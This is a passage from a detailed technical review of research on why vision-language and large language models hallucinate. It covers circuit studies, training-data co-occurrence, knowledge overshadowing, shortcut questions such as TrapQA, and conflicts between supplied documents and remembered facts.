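This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups. Attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come later, which lowers their average attention. Repetition instead lowers the average for real objects, because the model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object and repeats real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same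 position, the two kinds of object received about the same attention, so the model was apparently attending to the image even when it named objects that were not in it.

### Tracing the error through the network

Attention shows where information may have come from, but not whether it affected the answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested this more directly with activation patching. The method runs the same question through the model three times:

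1. The clean run uses the normal picture, and the researchers save the output of every component. The components are the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.
2. The corrupted run adds enough random noise to the picture's vectors to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.
3. The patched run keeps the noise but restores one component's saved output from the clean run.

The effect of a component is the change it makes to the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one:

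effect = (right − wrong) in the patched run − (right − wrong) in the corrupted run

If the difference is 0.2 with the noisy picture and rises to 1.0 when the researchers restore a component, its effect is 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tested each of five models on 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE. They compared each component's effect when the model correctly denied an absent object with its effect when the model wrongly said "yes". They assigned components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers to the visual grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on hallucinations to the hallucination pathway. Every model had both pathways, which together contained 26 to 48 components. The hallucination components were mostly in early layers and at the two ends of the network, and the grounding components in the middle and later layers.

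The grounding components pushed the model towards the right answer when it answered correctly and towards the wrong answer when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues interpret this reversal as the prior taking over components that normally carry visual evidence. But they selected these components for having larger effects on correct answers, so some difference between correct and hallucinated answers was inevitable. Restoring a component also tends to move the model back towards its answer in the clean run, which is wrong in a hallucination. The same reversal could occur if the encoder misidentified another object as a chair and the grounding components accurately transmitted that error.

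The researchers then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying its components' outputs by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. In LLaVA-1.6 they weakened only the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. They measured the results on 400 other questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, not taken from the paper, and assumes that half of the questions were about objects that were present, as in POPE generally.

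| Model | "Yes" to absent objects | Overall accuracy | Implied "no" to present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
| InternVL3 8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| InternVL3 14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 15% |

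Weakening the selected components reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76 percent, with the largest reduction in Llama. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce hallucinations in the three models where the researchers tried it. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five models.

But overall accuracy did not improve in any of the models. Since they said "yes" to fewer absent objects, they must have missed more of the objects that were there. In Llama, the implied share of missed objects more than doubled. Much of the effect may therefore come from the models saying "yes" less often rather than using the picture better.

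Liu and colleagues also tested the change on AMBER, which covers relations and attributes as well as objects. Relation errors fell by 36 to 47 percent in three models, while attribute errors barely changed in three. The correct answer to every AMBER question they used is "no", so a model that answers "no" more often would automatically do better. The uneven results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because a general shift towards "no" should have reduced attribute errors too.

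### Larger and newer models

Studies of this kind need access to a model's internals, so they use models whose weights anyone can download, usually small ones. Fang and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The five models in the circuit study have 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. All these models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Fang and colleagues report that the bias is harder to observe in stronger models, which can often use the picture to override a misleading caption when the conflict is simple.

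Small models have improved moderately at captioning. Chen and colleagues counted each object once per caption and found that 25.1 percent of the objects named by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 were hallucinated, compared with 20.8 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B and 15.1 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, which dates from 2026.

The internals of the leading models are mostly closed to outsiders, but researchers can still test these models without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio was above one half for every combination of leading model and benchmark tested, meaning that the images added less accuracy than the models achieved without them. The models also described the missing images and reasoned from those descriptions. The language prior may not explain all of these results, since models can pick up clues from the answer options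 in multiple-choice tests. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, therefore includes one control that removes the image and another that removes the question.

How much of its score a model keeps without the images depends heavily on the test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) consists of 522 tasks on intuitive visual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 percent without them, a ratio of 0.12. Without them, it solved 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time, which suggests that most of its successes were lucky guesses. In one apparent guess, it correctly answered that a puck had passed on a player's left side, though it got the question wrong all three times when it could see the puck.

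## Frequent associations that outweigh the prompt in large language models

A translation or summarisation model is trained for one task, so the obvious place to look for a misleading pattern is its training pairs. A large language model uses the same weights for every task, and an association that distorts its answer could come from anywhere in its pretraining text. The prompt takes the place of the source text, and it often contains no document. For example, a question about the capital of Canada identifies a fact without stating it, so the model has to answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights.

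A strong association can lead a model to recall the wrong fact about something the prompt names. This is a factuality error, and comparing the answer with the prompt would not reveal it. A model can also give an answer that a condition in the prompt rules out, which is a faithfulness error. Prompts that include a document contradicting the model's memory raise separate problems. The early evidence is mostly about recall, because researchers can compare recall with counts from the training text.

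### Facts whose words rarely appear together

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 relations, and counted how many Pile documents contained both the subject and each possible answer.

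All four models were less accurate on facts whose subject and answer seldom share a document. The largest, GPT-J, gave Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. Co-occurrence often predicts the correct answer, though. When the possible answers were limited to those that suited the relation, choosing the one that shared the most documents with the subject was right about 60 percent of the time, as often as GPT-J was.

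In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. This figure rose from zero, for correct answers that always accompany their subject, to 95 percent for those that almost never do. Much of that rise is arithmetic, because the fewer documents the correct answer appears in, the easier it is for another answer to appear in more. Stronger evidence is that even when the correct answer rarely appeared with the subject, the words GPT-J chose instead appeared in an average of 26 percent of the documents about the subject. A general preference for common names could explain some of this, because a name like London appears in documents about almost any subject.

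Larger models recalled more facts, but they still did worse on rare facts than on common ones. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text.

Kang and Choi then fine-tuned the open models on 70 percent of the facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose, but the models still had trouble with rare facts, even ones in the fine-tuning set. To address this, they removed up to half of the fine-tuning facts, starting with those whose subject and answer co-occurred most. Compared with removing the same number at random, this helped GPT-J learn the rare facts in the original set but made it worse on the common ones, unsurprisingly, since the filtered set kept more of the rare facts and fewer of the common ones. The filtering made practically no difference on new facts, because learning one obscure musician's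 birthplace doesn't help a model recall another's.

Later evidence suggests that the tendency to give well-known answers depends on the question. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikipedia pages in different languages. When GPT-3.5 gave the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, the median city it named had 186 such pages, compared with 75 for the correct city. When it gave the wrong director for a film, the median was 5 pages for the director it named and 21 for the correct one, so it tended to name more obscure people.

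### Fragments that trigger an answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend the idea of co-occurrence from pairs of words to fragments of a prompt. A fragment, or subsequence, is any selection of the prompt's tokens in their original order, with gaps allowed. Its association with a phrase in the output is:

Ψ(phrase, fragment) = log [p(phrase in output | fragment in prompt) / p(phrase in output)]

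Ψ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) averaged over all prompts that contain the fragment. If a phrase appears in 1 percent of all answers but in 20 percent of the answers to prompts with the fragment, Ψ is log 20, or about 3.0.

When the open model OLMo was asked to name a successful singer born in New York, adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" made it more likely to name Elton John, who composed songs for the film but was not born in New York. Sun and colleagues' theory adds up each answer's associations with all the fragments in the prompt, and the model gives the wrong answer if that answer's total is higher. The sum assumes that fragments occur independently of one another. This cannot be true, because every prompt containing "Lion King" also contains "King", so the theory is more useful for describing how associations compete than for calculating which answer the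 model will give.

To find the fragment behind an error, the researchers made 512 variants of each prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and searched for the fragment most strongly associated with the wrong answer. They then kept a fragment half as long as the prompt and filled the gaps with other text, in some cases random tokens. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the error 46.5 percent of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo did so 42.5 percent of the time. With fragments chosen by the next best method, the rates were 19.8 and 27.5 percent, respectively.

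When GPT-4o was asked to summarise a research paper from its link alone, it described a different, famous paper about Adam, a method for training neural networks. It named the Adam paper again when a similar link followed a sentence about a cat in an enchanted garden.

Because OLMo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could also check how often the wrong answer appeared in documents containing a trigger fragment. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the fragment reproduced the error. The result fits their account well, but proving that the frequency causes the errors would require controlling the training text.

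### Controlling the counts in training

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares much of its wording. In their example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un", a politician, because "North Korea" overshadows "singer".

Their definition compares two groups of training statements that share some tokens, X. The m common statements add the tokens a to X and have the answer A. The n rarer statements add the tokens b and have the answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives X with b but answers A. The relative error rate is:

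R = p(A | X with b) / p(A | X with a)

If a model answers A to 90 percent of the common prompts, where it is correct, and to 45 percent of the rarer ones, where it is wrong, R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities:

- P, the relative popularity of the common statements, is m/n.
- L, the relative length, is the number of tokens in X and b together divided by the number in b. In the North Korea example, X has six tokens and "singer" is one, so L is 7.
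- S is the size of the model, in parameters.

The researchers built the statements from randomly chosen tokens, so that neither meaning nor earlier knowledge could favour an answer. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and varied one quantity at a time. In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

R = α log(P/P₀)
R = β log(L/L₀)
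R = γ log(S/S₀)

The constants α, β and γ are the slopes of the three lines, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the points where the lines reach zero.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented facts about where events took place. R was 51.2 percent when the common answer was 10 times as frequent as the rare one and 74.4 percent when it was 100 times as frequent, so a tenfold increase in P added 23.2 percentage points. With P on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those two results predicts 60.4 percent at 25 to 1 and 67.4 percent at 50 to 1, close to the observed 59.4 and 67.8. The line would pass 100 percent at about 1,300 to 1, so the relation can only hold over a limited range.

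Popularity may matter because of how it affects the training loss. A model could ignore the distinguishing tokens and assign each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency. Its average loss on the answer would be 0.30 at 10 to 1 but only 0.06 at 100 to 1, so it would gain much less from learning the difference at 100 to 1. Zhang and colleagues instead derive a bound on the model's error for the common statements, which becomes tighter as m and L increase. The bound doesn't predict how often the model will get the rarer statements wrong.

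The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 paper's tests with random tokens, the average error rate was 77.3 percent for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 82.1 percent for one with 2.8 billion. The three sizes in between averaged between 78.4 and 78.7 percent. These models also learned from very small datasets compared with ordinary pretraining. The 2025 paper gives the size of its random-token dataset as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. Larger models' tendency to overgeneralise from so little text may not carry over to models trained on far more.

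The lines fitted to random tokens also predicted error rates after fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0 percent. For a true rate of 50 percent, that would be a prediction of 46 or 54 percent. But some of these tasks test memory more than attention to the prompt. In the location task, one group of training examples had five events labelled "Dubai" and one labelled "Istanbul". The "Istanbul" event was a company's move from Paris to London. Nothing in its description supports the label, so a model that answers "Dubai" has failed to memorise an arbitrary pairing. In the North Korea question, by contrast, the word "singer" is a reason to reject the answer.

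Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the prompt determines the answer. When asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a zero percent chance of finding it alive. When the prompt mentioned the dead cat within a longer description of the thought experiment, the model answered 50 percent. This is a single example from an older model, but the relation for L predicts this effect.

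A sentence's grammar can also act as a misleading cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data in which certain sequences of parts of speech were associated with certain subject areas. The models learned this association, which lowered their performance on questions about entities. For example, if nearly all training questions with a particular grammatical pattern were about geography, a model might treat any new question with that pattern as a geography question, whatever its words meant.

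### Known facts that models fail to apply

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested more recent models with TrapQA, a pair of question sets. For the first, Scientist QA, they paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled out one. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choice is between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the last condition rules out Einstein.

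The models answered 2,925 such questions without web access, first with only the two names and then with both profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, they answered two yes-or-no probes about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had.

| Model and setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles | Wrong with names only, when both probes were right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
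|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
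| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

With names only, error rates ranged from 2.50 to 37.23 percent, and in six of the eight settings, most of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. Lucky guesses on the probes can explain few of these cases. The right answer is always "yes" to one probe and "no" to the other, so a model that guessed each one independently would get both wrong as often as both right. DeepSeek without reasoning got both right on 1,741 questions and both wrong on only 51.

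Knowing the fact that rules out the wrong scientist seems particularly important. When GPT-5.2 with high thinking got only one probe right, it chose the wrong scientist 46.0 percent of the time if it had missed that fact, compared with 31.8 percent if it had missed the fact about the correct scientist. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings. Vision-language models had similar trouble rejecting volleyball as the women's sport in the beach photograph.

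It is less clear that frequent associations caused these errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3 percent of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, got 8.2 percent of them wrong, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a scientist and a particular award, job or institution, but they did not measure how common such links are in the training text. The errors may instead occur because the comparison takes more steps than a yes-or-no question. That would fit the large improvements in Claude and DeepSeek when they reasoned for longer, although Gemini did slightly worse. Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because it helped write the questions.

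The problem is not confined to scientists. GPT-5.2 got 11.4 percent wrong on a further 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

### The car wash

TrapQA contains 500 everyday questions in which the deciding condition is either stated in the prompt or a matter of common sense. Its motivating example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed.

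The test questions have the same form. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the user asks which version to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Gemini got 3.6 percent of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4 percent. On 211 questions, at least one of the four models was wrong. Some scenarios are so compressed that a person might also have to read them twice.

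Hu and colleagues took the misleading cues from a database of words that people associate with each other, so they did not measure frequencies in the training text either. A more direct test would change only the cue. If a model tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk when the car wash is 50 metres away and to drive when it is five kilometres away, the distance is determining its answer, and the second answer is correct for the wrong reason.

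### What the TrapQA theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem about when a shortcut wins. It treats a model as if it picked out a cue, k, in the prompt, z, and then a task, t, that goes with the cue. In the car-wash question, the shortcut cue kₛ is "50 metres", and its task tₛ is choosing transport by distance. The correct cue k* is "car wash", and its task t* is working out what washing a car requires. The frequency of a cue and task together in pretraining is π(k, t). With yₛ for "walk" and y* for "drive", the theorem states:

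p(yₛ | z) / p(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [p(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / p(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "is at least roughly". In words, the shortcut answer is at least about as probable as the correct one.

The theorem assumes that only the two candidate cues and their tasks matter, a reasonable simplification for a question with two options. It also assumes that each route almost always leads to its own answer, which is plausible when the answers are "walk" and "drive".

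Hu and colleagues' result depends mostly on their next assumption, that once the two candidates are fixed, the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the cues or between their tasks. In the Oslo example, the final odds were the prior odds multiplied by the evidence from the biography. The assumption sets that evidence to 1, leaving only the prior odds. It therefore presupposes that the prompt cannot overcome the prior, which is the question at issue. A model that cannot use the prompt to choose between two candidates will choose the more frequent one.

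The theorem's other premises come close to assuming its result. A shortcut is by definition the more frequent route, so the first ratio on the right is at least 1. The theorem also assumes that the shortcut gives its answer at least as high a probability as the correct route gives its own, so the second ratio is at least 1 too. The proof drops a third factor because it is bounded, but a bounded factor can still be small. If it were 0.05 and the second ratio were 1, a shortcut 15 times as frequent would have odds of only 0.75 to 1, and the correct answer would be more likely.

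Hu and colleagues say the assumption describes cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in pretraining, so the model never learned how to use context to choose between them. It does not describe their results in general. Supplying the scientists' profiles reduced the errors to almost none, so the prompt text affected which candidate the model chose.

They also give a more realistic version, in which the prompt can strengthen or weaken each route by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then sure to dominate if its prior odds exceed B². If B is 5, this means the shortcut must be more than 25 times as frequent as the correct route to guarantee that it dominates. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large B is for a particular model and prompt, and neither set of questions measures that.

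## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

Supplying the scientists' profiles almost eliminated the models' errors on TrapQA, but those profiles agreed with what the models had learned in training. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied document supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, supports another. For example, a company might raise its holiday allowance from 25 to 28 days and give its chatbot the new staff handbook. If the training text included the old handbook, the chatbot may still answer "25".

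### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by entity substitution. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting passage with a different answer of the same type. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in 1917. When the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

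They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29 percent. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, although most of them are errors too. For example, when a document was altered so that "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

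The researchers mainly tested T5, an encoder-decoder model, after fine-tuning it on Natural Questions, a set of Google users' questions. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Its ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its fine-tuning set and 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared there, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not. So the remembered answers that replaced those in the passage came largely from fine-tuning, or at least fine-tuning had made them easier to retrieve. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose from below 15 percent for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50 percent for the largest, with 11 billion.

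The ratio also depended on the passages used in fine-tuning. A search program had picked them, and some did not contain the answer. The less relevant the passages were, the more the fine-tuned model relied on memory, because it had learned from them that a passage often doesn't help. Training on passages that always contained the answer made the model rely on memory much less.

### Is it a mistake to reject the passage?

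Changing one name in a passage leaves other details that can still support the original answer. If "Germany" is replaced in a passage about the war that the United States entered in April 1917, the date still identifies the enemy as Germany, so the passage contains evidence for both answers. A model that answers "Germany" may be ignoring the passage, or it may be giving more weight to the date than to the name.

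Longpre and colleagues had people check samples of 80 to 100 passages. They found 84 percent of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82 percent of the altered passages and 91 percent of the originals, so even careful readers would not score 100 percent on this test. The researchers also made deliberately absurd substitutions, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as keeper of the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or number in familiar questions, the model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. Longpre and colleagues accept that a model may have "good reason to doubt" such a passage.

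Later researchers made the test more realistic. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used substitutes that would be correct answers to the same question in a different context. It also gave models several passages at once and found 2 to 15 percent memorisation even after the researchers had altered every passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out another weakness in the test. The ratio means little if the model never learned the original answer, because a low ratio may then reflect the lack of a memorised answer rather than a preference for the passage over memory.

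### Three regimes

By 2024 the published results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues had found models clinging to their memories, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models accepted fluently written false passages about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing different situations:

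- In Regime 1, the model receives a document and a question, and nothing else brings its own knowledge into play. The quality of the document should matter most.
- In Regime 2, the model's own answer and the conflicting document are both in the conversation. The strength of the model's knowledge should matter most.
- In Regime 3, the instructions specify which of the two to use, and should largely settle the matter.

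Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director was Gus Trikonis). Wikipedia page views served as an estimate of how well the models knew each subject. For Regime 2, the model first answered the question unaided, then received the false sentence in the next turn. For Regime 3, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer 100 of the questions using either only the document or only their own knowledge.

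The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. Each arrow goes from the figure for the least viewed third of the subjects to the figure for the most viewed third.

| Model | Regime 1: sentence alone | Regime 2: after answering | Regime 3: told to use own knowledge | Correct with no document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
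| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 11.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% | 50.6% | 49.1% |

In Regime 1, every model except Llama followed the false sentence in 94 to 100 percent of cases, however well known the subject was. T5 behaved very differently. Llama resisted more often on well-known subjects, usually when it had known the correct answer. A few of the claims it resisted were absurd, such as that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

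The last column shows that the models could recall only 40 to 62 percent of the answers correctly. This weakens the result somewhat, because in many cases the false sentence did not contradict a correct answer the model could have recalled. But failed recall can't fully explain the result. In another version of the test, the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 98.2 percent of cases where it could recall the correct answer and 98.3 percent where it could not.

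The models still answered from memory fairly often in Regime 2, mostly on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 kept to its own answer or avoided the false one in 29 percent of these cases. DeepSeek gave neither answer a quarter of the time, so its low figures overstate how often it kept to what it remembered. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the two versions of the test to the structure of the conversation, arguing that a model's own words in an earlier turn create a genuine commitment. However, the second turn also began with a statement that a new source disagreed, which the quoted version did not include. That warning alone could have prompted the models to weigh the two answers.

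Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models almost always gave the false answer. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave it, even though the sentence was still in the prompt. Telling a model to rely on the document takes almost no extra work, whereas Context-DPO requires further training and context-aware decoding requires an extra run of the model.

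Jeripity Venkata's experiment does not directly test the explanation for the disagreement between Longpre and Xie, because its false sentences were all equally blunt and their coherence was never varied. The models had also changed a great deal since 2021. T5 learned question answering from one dataset, while all five newer models were trained extensively to follow instructions.

### What tips the balance

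In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) varied the coherence of false context. They gave 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. When they replaced the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. This supports the idea that coherent documents are more persuasive, but repetition may also contribute, since merely stating the false capital twice raised the share of false answers in the Pythia models to between 85 and 97 percent.

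Larger models generally relied more on memory, as in the T5 experiment. In 17 of the 31 models, reliance on memory also increased with the country's familiarity. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect, perhaps because it was trained on enough text to learn even obscure capitals well. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, had no consistent effect. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced remembered answers by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models and increased them by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

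The wording of the prompt often mattered more than any of these. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital after a plain question, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". People tend to write "of course" before things everybody knows, so the phrase may make the familiar answer more likely.

The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were especially persuasive. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive, which is reasonable because "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is weak evidence about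 France. Larger and instruction-tuned models were less likely to accept the claims.

These results seem at odds with the near-total acceptance in Regime 1, but the tests differ in several ways. Capitals are much better known than the directors of minor films, and Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. The rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a single percentage for how often a model accepts what a document says would be misleading.

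*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that the documents search systems retrieve rarely conflict with what the model remembers, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. Augenstein's group also found that facts that change over time were harder to override than facts that never change. This is a problem because changing facts are the main reason to supply an up-to-date document.

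### Inside the network

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each weighting the earlier tokens in its own way. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. Jeripity Venkata adopts an explanation from Sun, Zang and colleagues' *ReDeEP* (2025), in which some heads copy information from the document and some feed-forward parts add remembered facts. On this account, the model favors remembered facts over the document when the copying heads fail to retain the document's information or the feed-forward parts add too much from memory.

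*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) instead looked for the influence of both memory and the document in the attention heads. It scored each head's contribution to the remembered answer and to the document's answer. It called the top 5 percent on the first score memory heads and the top 5 percent on the second context heads. According to the paper, the conflict arises where the later layers combine information from memory with information from the document.

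But a head may not have a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in Gemma, a small open model, while it answered questions about capitals. They picked the four heads whose removal did most to raise the probability of the false capital after a one-sentence substitution, by 11 to 18 percentage points. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage. Removing two of the same heads now lowered the probability of the false capital, by 13 and 17 points. Heads that had worked against the document in one case supported it in the other. (Li and colleagues call these four "context heads", although the first result would suggest the opposite label.)

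The effect of combining changes was also unpredictable. With the coherent passage, the correct capital had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues' explanation is that what a head does depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head can alter the role of those after it.

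Where a model stores the facts it remembers is also uncertain. Augenstein describes experiments in which removing most of the neurons in the feed-forward parts hardly changed a model's predictions, which is hard to explain if those neurons hold most of its knowledge. Researchers agree more about when the outcome becomes visible. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into word probabilities, and in every model family they tested, the probabilities of the remembered answer and the document's answer clearly separated only in the second half of the network.

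### Judging a statement by its familiarity

A document may also fail to support a statement that the model already accepts as true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving the model a premise and asking whether a hypothesis follows from it. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

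McKenna and colleagues asked language models whether a hypothesis followed from a premise, after replacing the premise's verb phrase with a random one so that the hypothesis should no longer follow. Separately, they asked the models whether each hypothesis was true. The models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that a hypothesis followed from the random premise if they had called it true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). The researchers call this attestation bias, after the idea that the training text attests the statement. LLaMA and PaLM had received only pretraining, so the bias did not come from instruction tuning.

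The test has some flaws. In a manual check, 9.6 percent of the random premises did imply the hypothesis, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct. A prompt of the form "Given this, is it true that...?" may also lead a model to judge whether the hypothesis is true rather than whether it follows from the premise, though the prompt included worked examples to explain the task.

"India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other country and food. Yet GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 percent of valid inferences with the original names, 66.5 percent with random uncommon names and 55.3 percent with random common ones. This further suggests that the original names helped the model retrieve remembered statements, and that names it associated with many other facts helped least.

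McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut, the relative frequency bias. With the names masked, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an invalid inference when the verb phrase in the hypothesis was more common than the one in the premise. This cue is partly valid, since general words are often implied by specific ones. Sprinting implies running, for example, and "run" is the more common word because it is more general. But a more common word does not always follow from a rarer one.

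The shortcuts had a large effect on accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one. For example, familiarity wrongly suggests that "Google owns YouTube" implies "Google bought YouTube", because both statements are familiar and true.

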